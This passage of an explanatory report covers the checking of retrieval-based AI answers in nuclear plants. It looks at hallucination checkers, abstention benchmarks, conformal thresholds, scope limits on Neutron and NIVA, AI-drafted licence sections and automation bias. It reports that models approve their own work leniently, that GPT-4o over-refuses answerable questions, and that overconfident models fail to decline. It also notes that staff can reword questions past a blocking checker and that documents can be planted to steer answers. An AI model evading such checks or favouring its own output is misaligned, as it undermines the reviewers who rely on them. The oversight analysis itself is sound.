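Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers are wrong. A checker correctly flags 40 of the wrong answers (80%) and mistakenly flags 95 of the 950 correct ones (10%). If the system withholds all 135 flagged answers, it shows 865, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among the answers shown falls from 5% to about 1.2%, and coverage, the share of questions the system answers, falls to 86.5%.

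Moving the threshold changes both figures. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two are equally invented.

| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 2% | 951 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 670 | 5 | 0.7% |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one blocks ten more wrong answers, but also 76 more correct ones. Moving from middle to strict blocks only five more wrong answers and another 190 correct ones. The strict setting may still be justified for torque values, and the loose one may be enough for background reading.

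If the software shows flagged answers with a warning instead of blocking them, staff see 135 warnings at the middle setting, and 95 of them are false alarms. Many people would soon ignore the warnings. If the software blocks flagged answers, staff have to search manually. A manual search took a median of 14.2 minutes in Ontario Power Generation's pilot, so 95 unnecessary searches would take about 22 hours.

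The calculation also assumes that the checker can detect every kind of wrong answer. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong answers repeat a superseded procedure. A support checker passes all 20 and catches 80% of the other 30, which is 24. The system then shows 881 answers, 26 of them wrong, for an error rate of about 3% instead of 1.2%. The plant needs the revision rule to catch the 20 answers that repeat the superseded procedure.

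### How accurate checkers are

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on general questions. It introduced a test set, TRIVIA+, in which people labelled every sentence of the answers as supported or not, and also used an older set, RAGTruth. The errors in both sets are ones models made in normal use.

The next table applies some of their results to the same 1,000 answers with 50 errors. The share of correct answers flagged is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned checker was a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained on labelled examples. The consistency check has a model answer the same question three more times and flags the original answer if the new ones disagree with it.

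| Checker and test set | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Answers shown | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, RAGTruth | 70% | 9% | 882 | 1.7% |
| Language model as judge, RAGTruth | 86% | 21% | 762 | 0.9% |
| Language model as judge, TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 684 | 1.3% |
| Consistency check, RAGTruth | 92% | 73% | 258 | 1.6% |

The hypothetical checker with rates of 80% and 10% is therefore somewhat better than these checkers. The consistency check caught the most errors, but it flagged so many correct answers that a system using it would show only a quarter of all answers, and a larger share of those would be wrong than with the judge.

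All the checkers did worse on long texts. The F1 score combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its flags that are right. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from about 0.72 to 0.62 when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Two of Ontario Power Generation's passages would be about that long.

A supplier's accuracy figure may also come from tests on planted errors, which are much easier to find than natural ones. The fine-tuned checker was right 99.6% of the time on a third set, in which a model had written wrong answers on request, but 73% of the time on the natural errors in TRIVIA+.

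Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, reports more favourable results. Across six applications, some checkers consistently detected wrong answers with high precision and recall. The 2026 tests also used old models, and a current judge may do better. Results vary so much between test sets that a plant would have to test a checker on its own documents.

For nuclear text, the best available indication comes from the NuScale benchmark, where Jeon and colleagues counted an answer as well grounded if its scores for support and for retrieved evidence were both at least 0.8. Blocking every answer below that threshold would have caught 9 of the 38 wrong answers (24%) and withheld 38 of the 162 correct ones (23%), so it would have worked about as well as blocking answers at random. A real checker might do better, since strict grading probably explains some of the 29 wrong answers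 that passed. But it would have less information, because one of the two scores requires a list of the correct evidence, which nobody has when a mechanic asks a new question.

### Errors that the generator and the checker share

A checker adds little if it misreads a passage in the same way as the generator. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had several language models write altered test questions and judge their own and each other's work. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those from other models. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, at 75.7% for its own questions and 97.3% in the cross-checks. The experiment concerned test questions, not answers about procedures, but it is a good reason to check answers with a different model from the one that wrote them.

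The same problem can inflate a checker's test results. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that one of their checkers was 93% accurate when scored against labels from a language model, but 74% accurate against labels from people. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes, citing a comparison of 21 model judges, that even a high rate of agreement with people can mislead. If 95% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

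Even a model from another supplier does not help if the passage itself is wrong or superseded.

### Whether the passages contain an answer

The software can also check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the generator writes anything. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. A′ does not have to be correct, because software that checks a live question cannot know the correct answer.

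| Passages retrieved for the torque question | Sufficient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training handout about bolts | No | It is on the topic but gives no torque |
| Revision 8 | Yes | It gives 70 |
| Revision 7 | Yes | It gives 85, which is plausible but wrong |
| Both revisions, without labels | No | Nothing shows which torque applies |
| Both revisions, with labels | Yes | The labels show that 70 is in force |

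A sufficiency check would therefore stop the mechanic from getting an answer based on the handout, but not one based on revision 7, so a plant needs both this check and the revision rule.

Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge whether the passages were sufficient in 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. With one worked example in its prompt, it was right 93% of the time. They then used it to sort about 1,450 general questions and compared how several 2024 models behaved with sufficient and insufficient passages.

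Retrieval made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%, and for GPT-4o only from 34% to 31%. Part of this drop is intended, since the passages answered some of the questions, but the rest is not. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. A passage that mentions the valve but not the torque could therefore be worse for the mechanic than no passage.

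The models also correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. They argue against declining every time the passages are insufficient, because the system would lose these answers. This makes sense for general questions, but a system used in a plant should probably still decline, because the mechanic has no document to check the answer against.

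Their own method combines the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and declines to answer when the predicted risk is too high. This raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2 to 10% in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone, but made no difference for Gemma on one of the question sets. To save computation, they split the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole as sufficient if any piece was. This shortcut would be a mistake in a plant, because if revision 7 were in one piece and revision 8 in another, each piece would look sufficient by itself and the check would miss the conflict between them.

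When the retrieved passages are insufficient, a system can also search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one agent compares a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and sends the system back to look for it. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies, and the first search finds nothing on allergies. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with ordinary retrieval, but these are the company's own tests on general questions, and they do not show how often the system answers when it should decline. The agent also looks only for what the user requested, so a mechanic who asks for the torque would not trigger a search for the pressure warning.

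### Too few refusals and too many

The simplest way to get a model to decline is to put an instruction in its prompt. This works when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models. A prompt may therefore be enough when no procedure covers the question, but it is a weak safeguard when the model retrieves an outdated revision of a procedure.

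Muhamed and colleagues tested whether more than 30 models would decline to answer when they should. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and altered the questions or their passages in one of six ways. For example, they removed the key fact or added a contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million, which is similar to two torque values for the same valve. The models had to decline and give the right reason. With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did so in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, the best model was DeepSeek-R1 at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%.

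These scores are stricter than a plant needs, because a model got no credit for declining for the wrong reason, even though the mechanic would still have been safe. But the models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. More than 73% of their responses came with the highest possible confidence, although only 40 to 69% were right.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The first figure alone would make the model look very safe, but with so many refusals, plant staff would probably soon go back to the old search system.

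They might also reword the question until the system answers. Suppose the generator keeps producing the same wrong torque value and the checker blocks it 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of it getting through at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The software should therefore detect reworded questions and keep the block in place.

A useful refusal gives the reason and a next step, for example, "Revisions 7 and 8 give different torques. Open the current procedure." The mechanic then loses one minute instead of fifteen and has less reason to try again.

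### Setting a threshold from test questions

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of errors in one set of documents and 60% in another. Conformal methods use graded test questions to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Suppose engineers have graded the system's answers to 99 test questions, and the plant wants at least 95% of answers to show only correct statements.

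1. The checker scores each statement in the 99 answers.
2. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that would remove all its false statements. If the only false statement, "Retighten after 24 hours", scored 0.61, the threshold for that answer is 0.61.
3. The software sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes number k, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99 and α, the error rate allowed, is 0.05, so k is 95.
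4. From then on, the software keeps only statements that score above this threshold.

If a new question resembles the test questions, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99. The chance that it is no higher than number 95 is therefore at least 95%. The method makes no other assumption about the model or the scores, but it needs enough test questions, because k cannot be larger than n. Limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1% require at least 19, 99 and 999 graded questions, respectively.

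The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An empty answer counts as correct, so a bad checker can meet any limit by removing almost everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict limits often left little or nothing to read. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also points out that raising the threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scorer. The standard method also deletes single statements, which could include the restriction to the new gasket. A plant could instead use the same calculation to decide whether to show or block the whole answer.

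### When the plant changes

The guarantee holds only if future questions and answers are exchangeable with those in the test set, meaning that a new question could have been any one of the test questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by setting the threshold on statements from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from smaller models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true statements with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply. Adding similar false statements to the test set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

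Changes to the search software can have the same effect. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, used a conformal method to select passages. The method improved answers by up to 6% on some data sets, but its guarantee did not hold in general because it depended on how the retriever was set up. The behaviour of these methods is less well understood in systems that search in several dependent steps, like Ontario Power Generation's agents, according to *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

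A plant modification can break the guarantee even if the software stays the same. Suppose the checker lets through errors in 3% of answers about stable procedures and 23% of answers about recently revised ones, which exist in two versions. In the test set, one question in ten concerned a revised procedure, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, which is the limit. Then the plant replaces gaskets throughout the unit during an outage, and four questions in ten now concern revised procedures. With the same threshold, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 23% = 11%, and nothing on the screen shows that it exceeds the limit.

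The 5% was also only an average. The mechanic with a newly revised procedure had a 23% chance of a wrong answer from the start. A plant can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of question, but each threshold needs its own graded test questions.

After a planned modification, engineers can write new test questions and reset the threshold before staff rely on the tool again. Until then, the software could open the current procedure instead of answering. During an unusual event, such as a leak during start-up, engineers have no time to write new questions or reset the threshold. Staff will ask about combinations of equipment and conditions that the test set does not contain, so the error rate measured on routine questions no longer applies.

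## Limiting what the system may search, answer and do

Engineers cannot write test questions for every leak or start-up problem, but they can restrict the system to the kinds of work it has been tested on. A plant can limit which documents the system searches, which questions it accepts, what staff may do with its output, and which other systems it can reach.

| Limit on | Failure it prevents | How the plant enforces it | How staff may get round it |
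|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | An answer from revision 7, an unapproved draft or another unit's procedure | Software leaves them out of the search | Switching on the search of old records and leaving it on |
| Questions | A guess about something that needs an engineer's judgement | A question classifier, or a form with fixed fields | Rewording the question |
| Use of the output | Work based on a summary that nobody has approved | Mostly written rules and training | Not opening the procedure |
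| Connections | A wrong answer that changes a record or a machine setting before anyone sees it | Separate networks and read-only accounts | Copying the output by hand |

### How the limits work

The document filter runs before the generator receives anything, so if it excludes revision 7, no wording of the question can bring that revision back. However, engineers who investigate past failures need the old records, so the plant will probably let them turn the filter off. A mechanic who later uses the same terminal might not notice that it is off, so the software should restore the filter at the start of every session.

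Limits on questions are less reliable because the software has to interpret what the user typed. "What is the bolt torque?" is a lookup, while "Can I reuse the old gasket?" needs an engineer's judgement. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 questions need that judgement, and a classifier stops 90% of them and 3% of the rest. It would miss four of the 40 and turn away about 29 ordinary questions. For common lookups, a form would avoid this problem. The mechanic would choose the valve's tag and "torque" from a menu, so the software would not have to work out which valve the mechanic meant.

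Limits on use depend mostly on people following them. A plant can require that mechanics use a summary only to find the procedure, never to replace it, but the software cannot tell whether a mechanic opened or read the procedure. It can make relying on the summary alone less convenient, for example by showing torque values only on the page of the current procedure. Without such help, this is the limit that workers are most likely to gradually stop following when a shift is busy.

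The limit on connections is the hardest for a worker to bypass, because an account without permission to change a record cannot change it. Without this limit, a tool could create a work order with the wrong torque, 85 newton metres, and the mechanic would receive that figure in an official document. The limit matters more for agents that plan their own steps, since they may take several actions before anyone reads the result. But it does not stop a mechanic from reading a wrong figure in an answer and setting the wrench to it.

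### The limits on Neutron and NIVA

PG&E runs Neutron on eight Nvidia processors at Diablo Canyon. PG&E's Maureen Zawalick and Atomic Canyon's Trey Lauderdale told The Markup that the installation has no cloud access, to keep sensitive documents on site. Business Insider reports that the tool reaches the plant's six record systems "via the internet, not the cloud". "The internet" here probably means an internal network, because Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes Neutron Enterprise, the version for companies, as running behind the customer's firewall.

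Installing the model on site protects the documents but doesn't protect the mechanic from errors, because a local model can misread a procedure just as easily as one in a distant data centre. It does help accuracy indirectly, since the plant should be able to decide when the model changes and retest it first. Staff could still expose the documents by pasting a procedure into a public chatbot, especially if the approved tool often refuses to answer.

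PG&E and Atomic Canyon present Neutron as separate from the running of the plant. Zawalick called it a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker", and Lauderdale told The Markup that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant "right now". By their account, licensed operators and other qualified staff still make the decisions. The Markup's article does not describe a technical barrier between Neutron and the control systems, or say whether Neutron can write to the six record systems or only read them. An inspector could usefully ask about both, since it is much easier to relax a rule about who decides than to connect systems that have no network link.

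NIVA serves many companies, so it has a different kind of access limit. According to Austin, users in the pilot needed a login from INPO, the project's sponsor, and special permission. The login keeps outsiders from seeing shared event reports, and it could let INPO record who asked what. The login probably cannot show whether a user is qualified for the job at hand, which only the plant knows. The project's oversight committee has members from INPO, EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and five utilities, including PG&E and Ontario Power Generation.

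Each of NIVA's two working assistants covers only certain kinds of record, which also limits to some extent the documents NIVA can search and the questions it can answer. The limits on its connections are less clear. Austin's diagram of the proposed architecture includes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside data and software. NIVA needs something like this because its partners keep their own data and infrastructure. The protocol can carry a request to read a report or a command to change a record, so the safety of the connection depends on the permissions each partner grants.

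### Who may add documents

Limiting a system to certain documents is effective only to the extent that someone controls what enters the corpus. If Neutron indexes everything in the six record systems, anyone who can file a record in one of them can add to its corpus. That could include a contractor who uploads a vendor's draft or an instructor who saves a handout with last year's torque value. Neither Business Insider nor The Markup explains whether someone approves documents before Neutron can search them. Austin's presentation indicates that NIVA's partners keep control of their data, which suggests that each decides what to share, but it does not specify who may add or remove documents.

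Plants already have staff who control the release of procedures, and the simplest arrangement is to give them the same authority over the corpus. One person would propose a document, another would approve it along with its revision, unit and permitted use, and the software would log both names. Control over the corpus also matters for security, because someone could add a document to steer the system's answers.

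### What a narrow scope leaves untouched

Even if the corpus contains only current, approved procedures, the generator can omit "for the new gasket only" when summarizing revision 8. Restricting the corpus prevents errors that come from mixing in a forbidden document, but other errors in summaries of permitted documents remain as likely as before.

A narrow corpus can also create errors, because it contains answers to fewer questions. Suppose removing the old records and handouts raises the number of unanswerable questions from 50 to 150 in every 1,000. A generator that invents answers to 6% of such questions would then give nine false answers instead of three. The plant therefore has more need of a check for missing evidence after it narrows the corpus.

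Some of the excluded documents may also matter to the job. Another plant may have reported that the new gasket leaks at 70 newton metres, or an engineer may have suspended revision 8 that morning in a notice that is not yet indexed. The mechanic would receive a correct summary of revision 8 and no sign that either document exists. The software could run a second search over the wider collection and list only each document's title, date and status. The mechanic would then learn that a notice exists, and the generator could not mix its contents into the answer.

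### From search to troubleshooting

NIVA's third assistant would have looser limits on both the questions it answers and how it may be used. EPRI (2026), which leads this part of the project, describes it as "AI-assisted problem diagnosis and resolution using industry expertise". Austin's March 2026 schedule put this troubleshooting module in the second quarter, but the August launch reported by World Nuclear News included only the other two assistants.

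If the mechanic asks why the valve cover is leaking and what to do about it, no passage contains the answer, so the system has to infer a cause from the symptoms, choose a remedy and put the steps in order. Citations can support each sentence of its answer without supporting the diagnosis. For example, three genuine reports of leaks from damaged gaskets do not show that this gasket is damaged. Nuclear Engineering International reports that every NIVA answer has inline citations that staff can check. Such citations are a strong safeguard for facts taken from a report but a weaker one for plans.

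Because NIVA and Neutron are separate products, NIVA's troubleshooting plans would be based on what worked at other plants, which may have used different gaskets and torques, unless the developers connect it to the plant records in Neutron. A safer first version would list possible causes with the records behind each one, and leave the choice of test and repair to the plant's engineers and procedures. EPRI's use of the word "resolution" suggests that it intends the product to do more than this.

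### A 208-page draft in one day

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy announced a demonstration in which a language model drafted part of a licence application. The department authorises some experimental reactors under its own rules, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. A developer who moves from departmental authorisation to an NRC licence has to present much of the same safety information in a different form. The department worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar, whose RAG tool, Gordian, converted the information.

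The main input was a preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a design that the National Reactor Innovation Center maintains at Idaho National Laboratory. Gordian could also search two other safety analyses from the laboratory, federal regulations and the NRC's public records. Experts wrote instructions for each step, which the team calls skill modules. In these, they listed the requirements for each section, told the model to write only what it could cite, and included routines for checking its own work. The result was a 208-page document with citations.

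Sources describe the document differently. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application and names the NRC as a collaborator. The Department of Energy (2026) refers to sections equivalent to an application and does not list the NRC among its partners. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) says the tool produced chapter 5, so the document was a draft of one part of an application for a generic reactor.

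The only measurement in these accounts is time. Gordian took about a day, and the department estimates that a team of people typically needs four to six weeks. The accounts don't indicate that anyone timed a team on the same task, and Gordian's day does not include the review. At 15 minutes a page, one careful reading of 208 pages would take 52 hours, excluding corrections. The comparison is therefore between an unreviewed draft and what may be a finished one, though the saving could still be large.

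One expert reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. According to a department spokesperson quoted in Nuclear News, the review found the draft "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. Neither the department nor Nuclear News says how many errors there were or how long the review took. The team was still developing a way to score Gordian's performance, as well as a second AI tool to check drafts against NRC guidance.

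The one weakness the spokesperson named was that Gordian sometimes failed to distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 250 to 280 °C and must never exceed 320 °C. A draft that gives 320 °C as the top of the operating range leaves no margin between normal running and the limit, although both the number and the citation may be right. This kind of mistake is hard to reconcile with the department's claim in its announcement that Gordian's engineering tools ensure its output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

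The spokesperson also credited Gordian with flagging missing or inconsistent information in the source documents that several rounds of human review might have missed. Finding gaps is closer to search than to drafting, and a plant could use a tool for this without letting it write anything. The accounts do not show how many gaps Gordian found or missed.

The department also cites a study for the claim that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review times by as much as 50%. The figure appears in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to test a different tool, made by Microsoft, and reports no results. The researchers hope to achieve the 50% reduction by linking design data to safety documents.

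But their proposed test is much better than the demonstration. The tool would write a safety analysis for a test facility that already has an approved one. Safety analysts who had no part in the approved version would score the new one against a checklist and compare the two. The team would also generate sections repeatedly to see whether the content stays the same, and ask the tool about matters outside the documents. Finally, department staff would carry out a mock regulatory review.

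A significant weakness of the test is that the team would choose the source documents for each section using the approved analysis and advice from the people who wrote it. People would therefore have already decided which calculations and hazards are relevant, which is a large part of the work. A good score would show that the tool can write up the right evidence, but not that it can find that evidence for a new reactor.

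### Whether drafting is safety work

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, object to the idea behind such projects. Sofia Guerra is a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf is the institute's chief AI scientist. They argue that the main purpose of licensing is to have engineers identify hazards, compare designs and work out why the plant is safe. The application records that reasoning. The process is based on the principle that whoever is responsible for a risk should understand and control it, and an operator who receives a finished draft may not understand the reasoning in it.

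Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that errors in such drafts would be hard to find, because a model can write text that looks compliant but misstates a rule or a dose limit, and reviewers tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias). Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a review careful enough to counter this would take more work than writing the document without AI. They cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The experiment tested early-2025 tools on software work, so it shows that AI may not save time, but not that it would make licensing slower. The next section covers how well experts find errors in such drafts.

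Some of their evidence about accuracy is weaker. They contrast the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. But the models answered without documents, and a score on a hard quiz is not comparable to the reliability of a safety system. Their use of Peters and Chin-Yee's results is more relevant, because a lost condition is a plausible error in a licence document. They also cite a NASA literature review that found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise the writing of safety arguments. The Gordian demonstration, four months after their report, did not fill that gap.

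The Department of Energy answers that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the office wants AI tools to write drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. This does not settle the disagreement over whether people who review an argument understand it as well as those who construct it.

The answer probably depends on the document. In the demonstration, experts had already analysed the reactor, and the tool mainly moved their analysis into another format. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection has less force there, although the confusion of limits with operating ranges shows that even changing the format requires some understanding. The objection applies fully to the last stage that Sinha Roy and colleagues plan, in which the tool would draft a safety analysis from individual pieces of design data. It would also apply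 if Diablo Canyon used Neutron to write revision 9 of the valve procedure. An engineer who writes the procedure by hand has to ask why 85 newton metres would crush the new gasket, and might then notice that another valve has the same problem.

| Objection | Document search | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose understanding of the risks | Applies only if summaries replace reading | Applies, most of all when the tool drafts from design data |
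| Plausible text hides small errors | Applies to summaries, not to lists of documents | Applies |
| Checking takes as long as doing the work | Weak for a single value, which takes a minute to check | Serious for 208 pages |
| Sensitive data reaches an AI company | Depends on where the system runs | Depends on where the system runs |

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in the entire process. The argument about understanding supports a ban on AI drafting more strongly than a ban on AI search. Taken literally, the proposal would also stop a licensing engineer from using a generated summary to find an old NRC filing, even if the engineer then read the filing and wrote the application alone.

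### Whether use will stay narrow

Tamara Kneese, who directs a programme on climate and technology at the research group Data & Society, acknowledged in The Markup that AI can make a narrow document search more efficient. But she doubted that a plant would use generative AI for one task and "then call it a day", and thought PG&E's plans deserved more scrutiny.

PG&E never promised to limit Neutron to search, and when it announced the tool in November 2024, Zawalick told the trade publication Utility Dive that it could later help with maintenance, operations, design and engineering. Some local officials seem to have understood the limits differently. In The Markup's article five months later, county supervisor Heather Moreno called Neutron a good first step because "it will not be used for operations". She may have meant that it would not run the reactor, which is still true, but staff now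 use it to retrieve operating procedures.

Atomic Canyon has also widened its plans. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes an agreement with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to automate parts of licence review. Lauderdale argued that the NRC and the industry would need AI to meet a new 18-month deadline for decisions on reactor applications. This expansion and NIVA's troubleshooting assistant largely bear out Kneese's prediction. Everstar also treats licensing as the first step of a plan that extends to design, manufacturing and operations.

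None of these projects connects a language model to plant controls, but some officials hope for far more automation in future reactors. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, showed a slide in December 2025 with an estimate of less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. He was describing software that interprets live plant data, a different technology from document search. Khlaaf told 404 Media that the slide, together with AI-written safety analyses, showed a concerted effort to move people out of the process. The slide is evidence of what one senior official wants, but it does not show that a search tool will become a control system.

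Lauderdale responds to such worries by saying that the industry's caution acts as a "natural buffer". He told The Markup that his company would add other "non-risky" activities one at a time as trust grew, and that he would want regulation for any use that introduces risk. Adding uses one at a time is sensible, because a plant can test each before starting the next. But the supplier and its customers would decide what counts as non-risky, and both benefit from a broad definition. Trust is also a poor guide to a new task, because a year of correct document searches does not show whether the same system can diagnose a leak.

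Outside approval can also become outdated when a system is extended. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that first heard of the Atomic Canyon deal from the news, examined Neutron in December 2024 and January 2025, when the plan was to begin with public regulatory records. It had no safety concerns. PG&E later extended the tool, and the committee's consultant saw it again in December 2025, but a plant without such a committee might never get a second outside review.

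A plant could handle a new use of the system as it handles a change to equipment. Someone would write down the new documents, questions, uses and connections, engineers would test the system on the new kind of question, and a named manager would approve the change. This works best for limits that the software enforces, because adding a connection or more documents requires a request, which leaves a record. Nobody files a request when mechanics gradually stop opening the procedure, so the plant would have to look for that change, for instance by comparing how many summaries and procedures staff open.

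## Review by qualified experts

When mechanics stop opening the procedure, they act on the model's answer without anyone comparing it with the approved text. For a quick lookup, the reviewer is normally the mechanic who asked the question. A draft procedure or licence document goes to another engineer, who has hours or days to review it instead of minutes. Either reviewer can miss an error by checking only part of what matters, or by trusting the model's output too much to check it properly.

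### Four checks on one answer

Suppose the assistant answers, "Tighten the cover bolts to 70 newton metres," and cites page 12 of revision 8. A full review of this answer has four parts.

| Check | What the mechanic does | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Goes to page 12 instead of trusting the link | A citation to a page that gives no torque |
| Confirm the revision and that it applies | Looks up the current revision in the document-control system and compares the valve, reactor unit and gasket with those in the procedure | "85 newton metres" from revision 7, or a torque for the other unit |
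| Compare each statement | Matches every number, unit and step with the text | "70 foot-pounds", or an invented step |
| Search for what is missing | Reads the surrounding procedure and looks for each condition and warning in the answer | No mention of the gasket or of the pressure in the line |

Checking only the cited passage will not reveal what the answer omits. For example, a mechanic clicks the link and sees "70 newton metres" highlighted on page 12, which matches the answer. But the words "for the new gasket only" are on the next line, and the warning to release the pressure is on page 11. A mechanic who stops at the highlighted sentence could leave an old gasket too loose to seal, or start work on a pressurised line.

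To find an omission, the reviewer has to list the conditions and warnings in the source document and check whether the answer includes them. This is the slowest check, and it has no obvious end. The reviewer can reach page 11 by turning one page, but a notice suspending revision 8 would be in a different document. A plant could limit the check to, for example, the whole section of the procedure and any open notices about the valve.

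A mechanic who does all this has read the approved instructions and no longer needs the summary, but the assistant has still saved time by finding the right page.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Much of the early research was in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights for two kinds of error. A pilot makes a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the automation, and an omission error by missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. A mechanic who sets the wrench to 85 because the assistant gave that figure makes a commission error, and one who forgets the pressure because the answer left out the warning makes an omission error.

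Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. The article suggests that some may have acted more from self-doubt than from trust in the computer, because pilots who have not been watching closely may assume they have missed something.

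*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, gives more detailed figures, though for students instead of pilots. Eighty students did a simulated flying task on a computer, with a target to track, a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

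Out of 100 events, students with the aid handled about 89 correctly and students without it about 84. But the aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or about two thirds. The aid therefore improved overall accuracy but caused errors that rarely occurred without it. A plant that measured only average accuracy would see the improvement but could miss the new errors.

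The students had only seconds to respond while tracking the target with a joystick, so a mechanic with several minutes might do better. But the students had the correct information on the same screen as the wrong instruction, whereas the mechanic has to open another document to find it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The closest experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, along with ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received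 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unchanged advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

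These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the entire loss came from the other three, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. The trial is also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, so six seem to be missing from the results.

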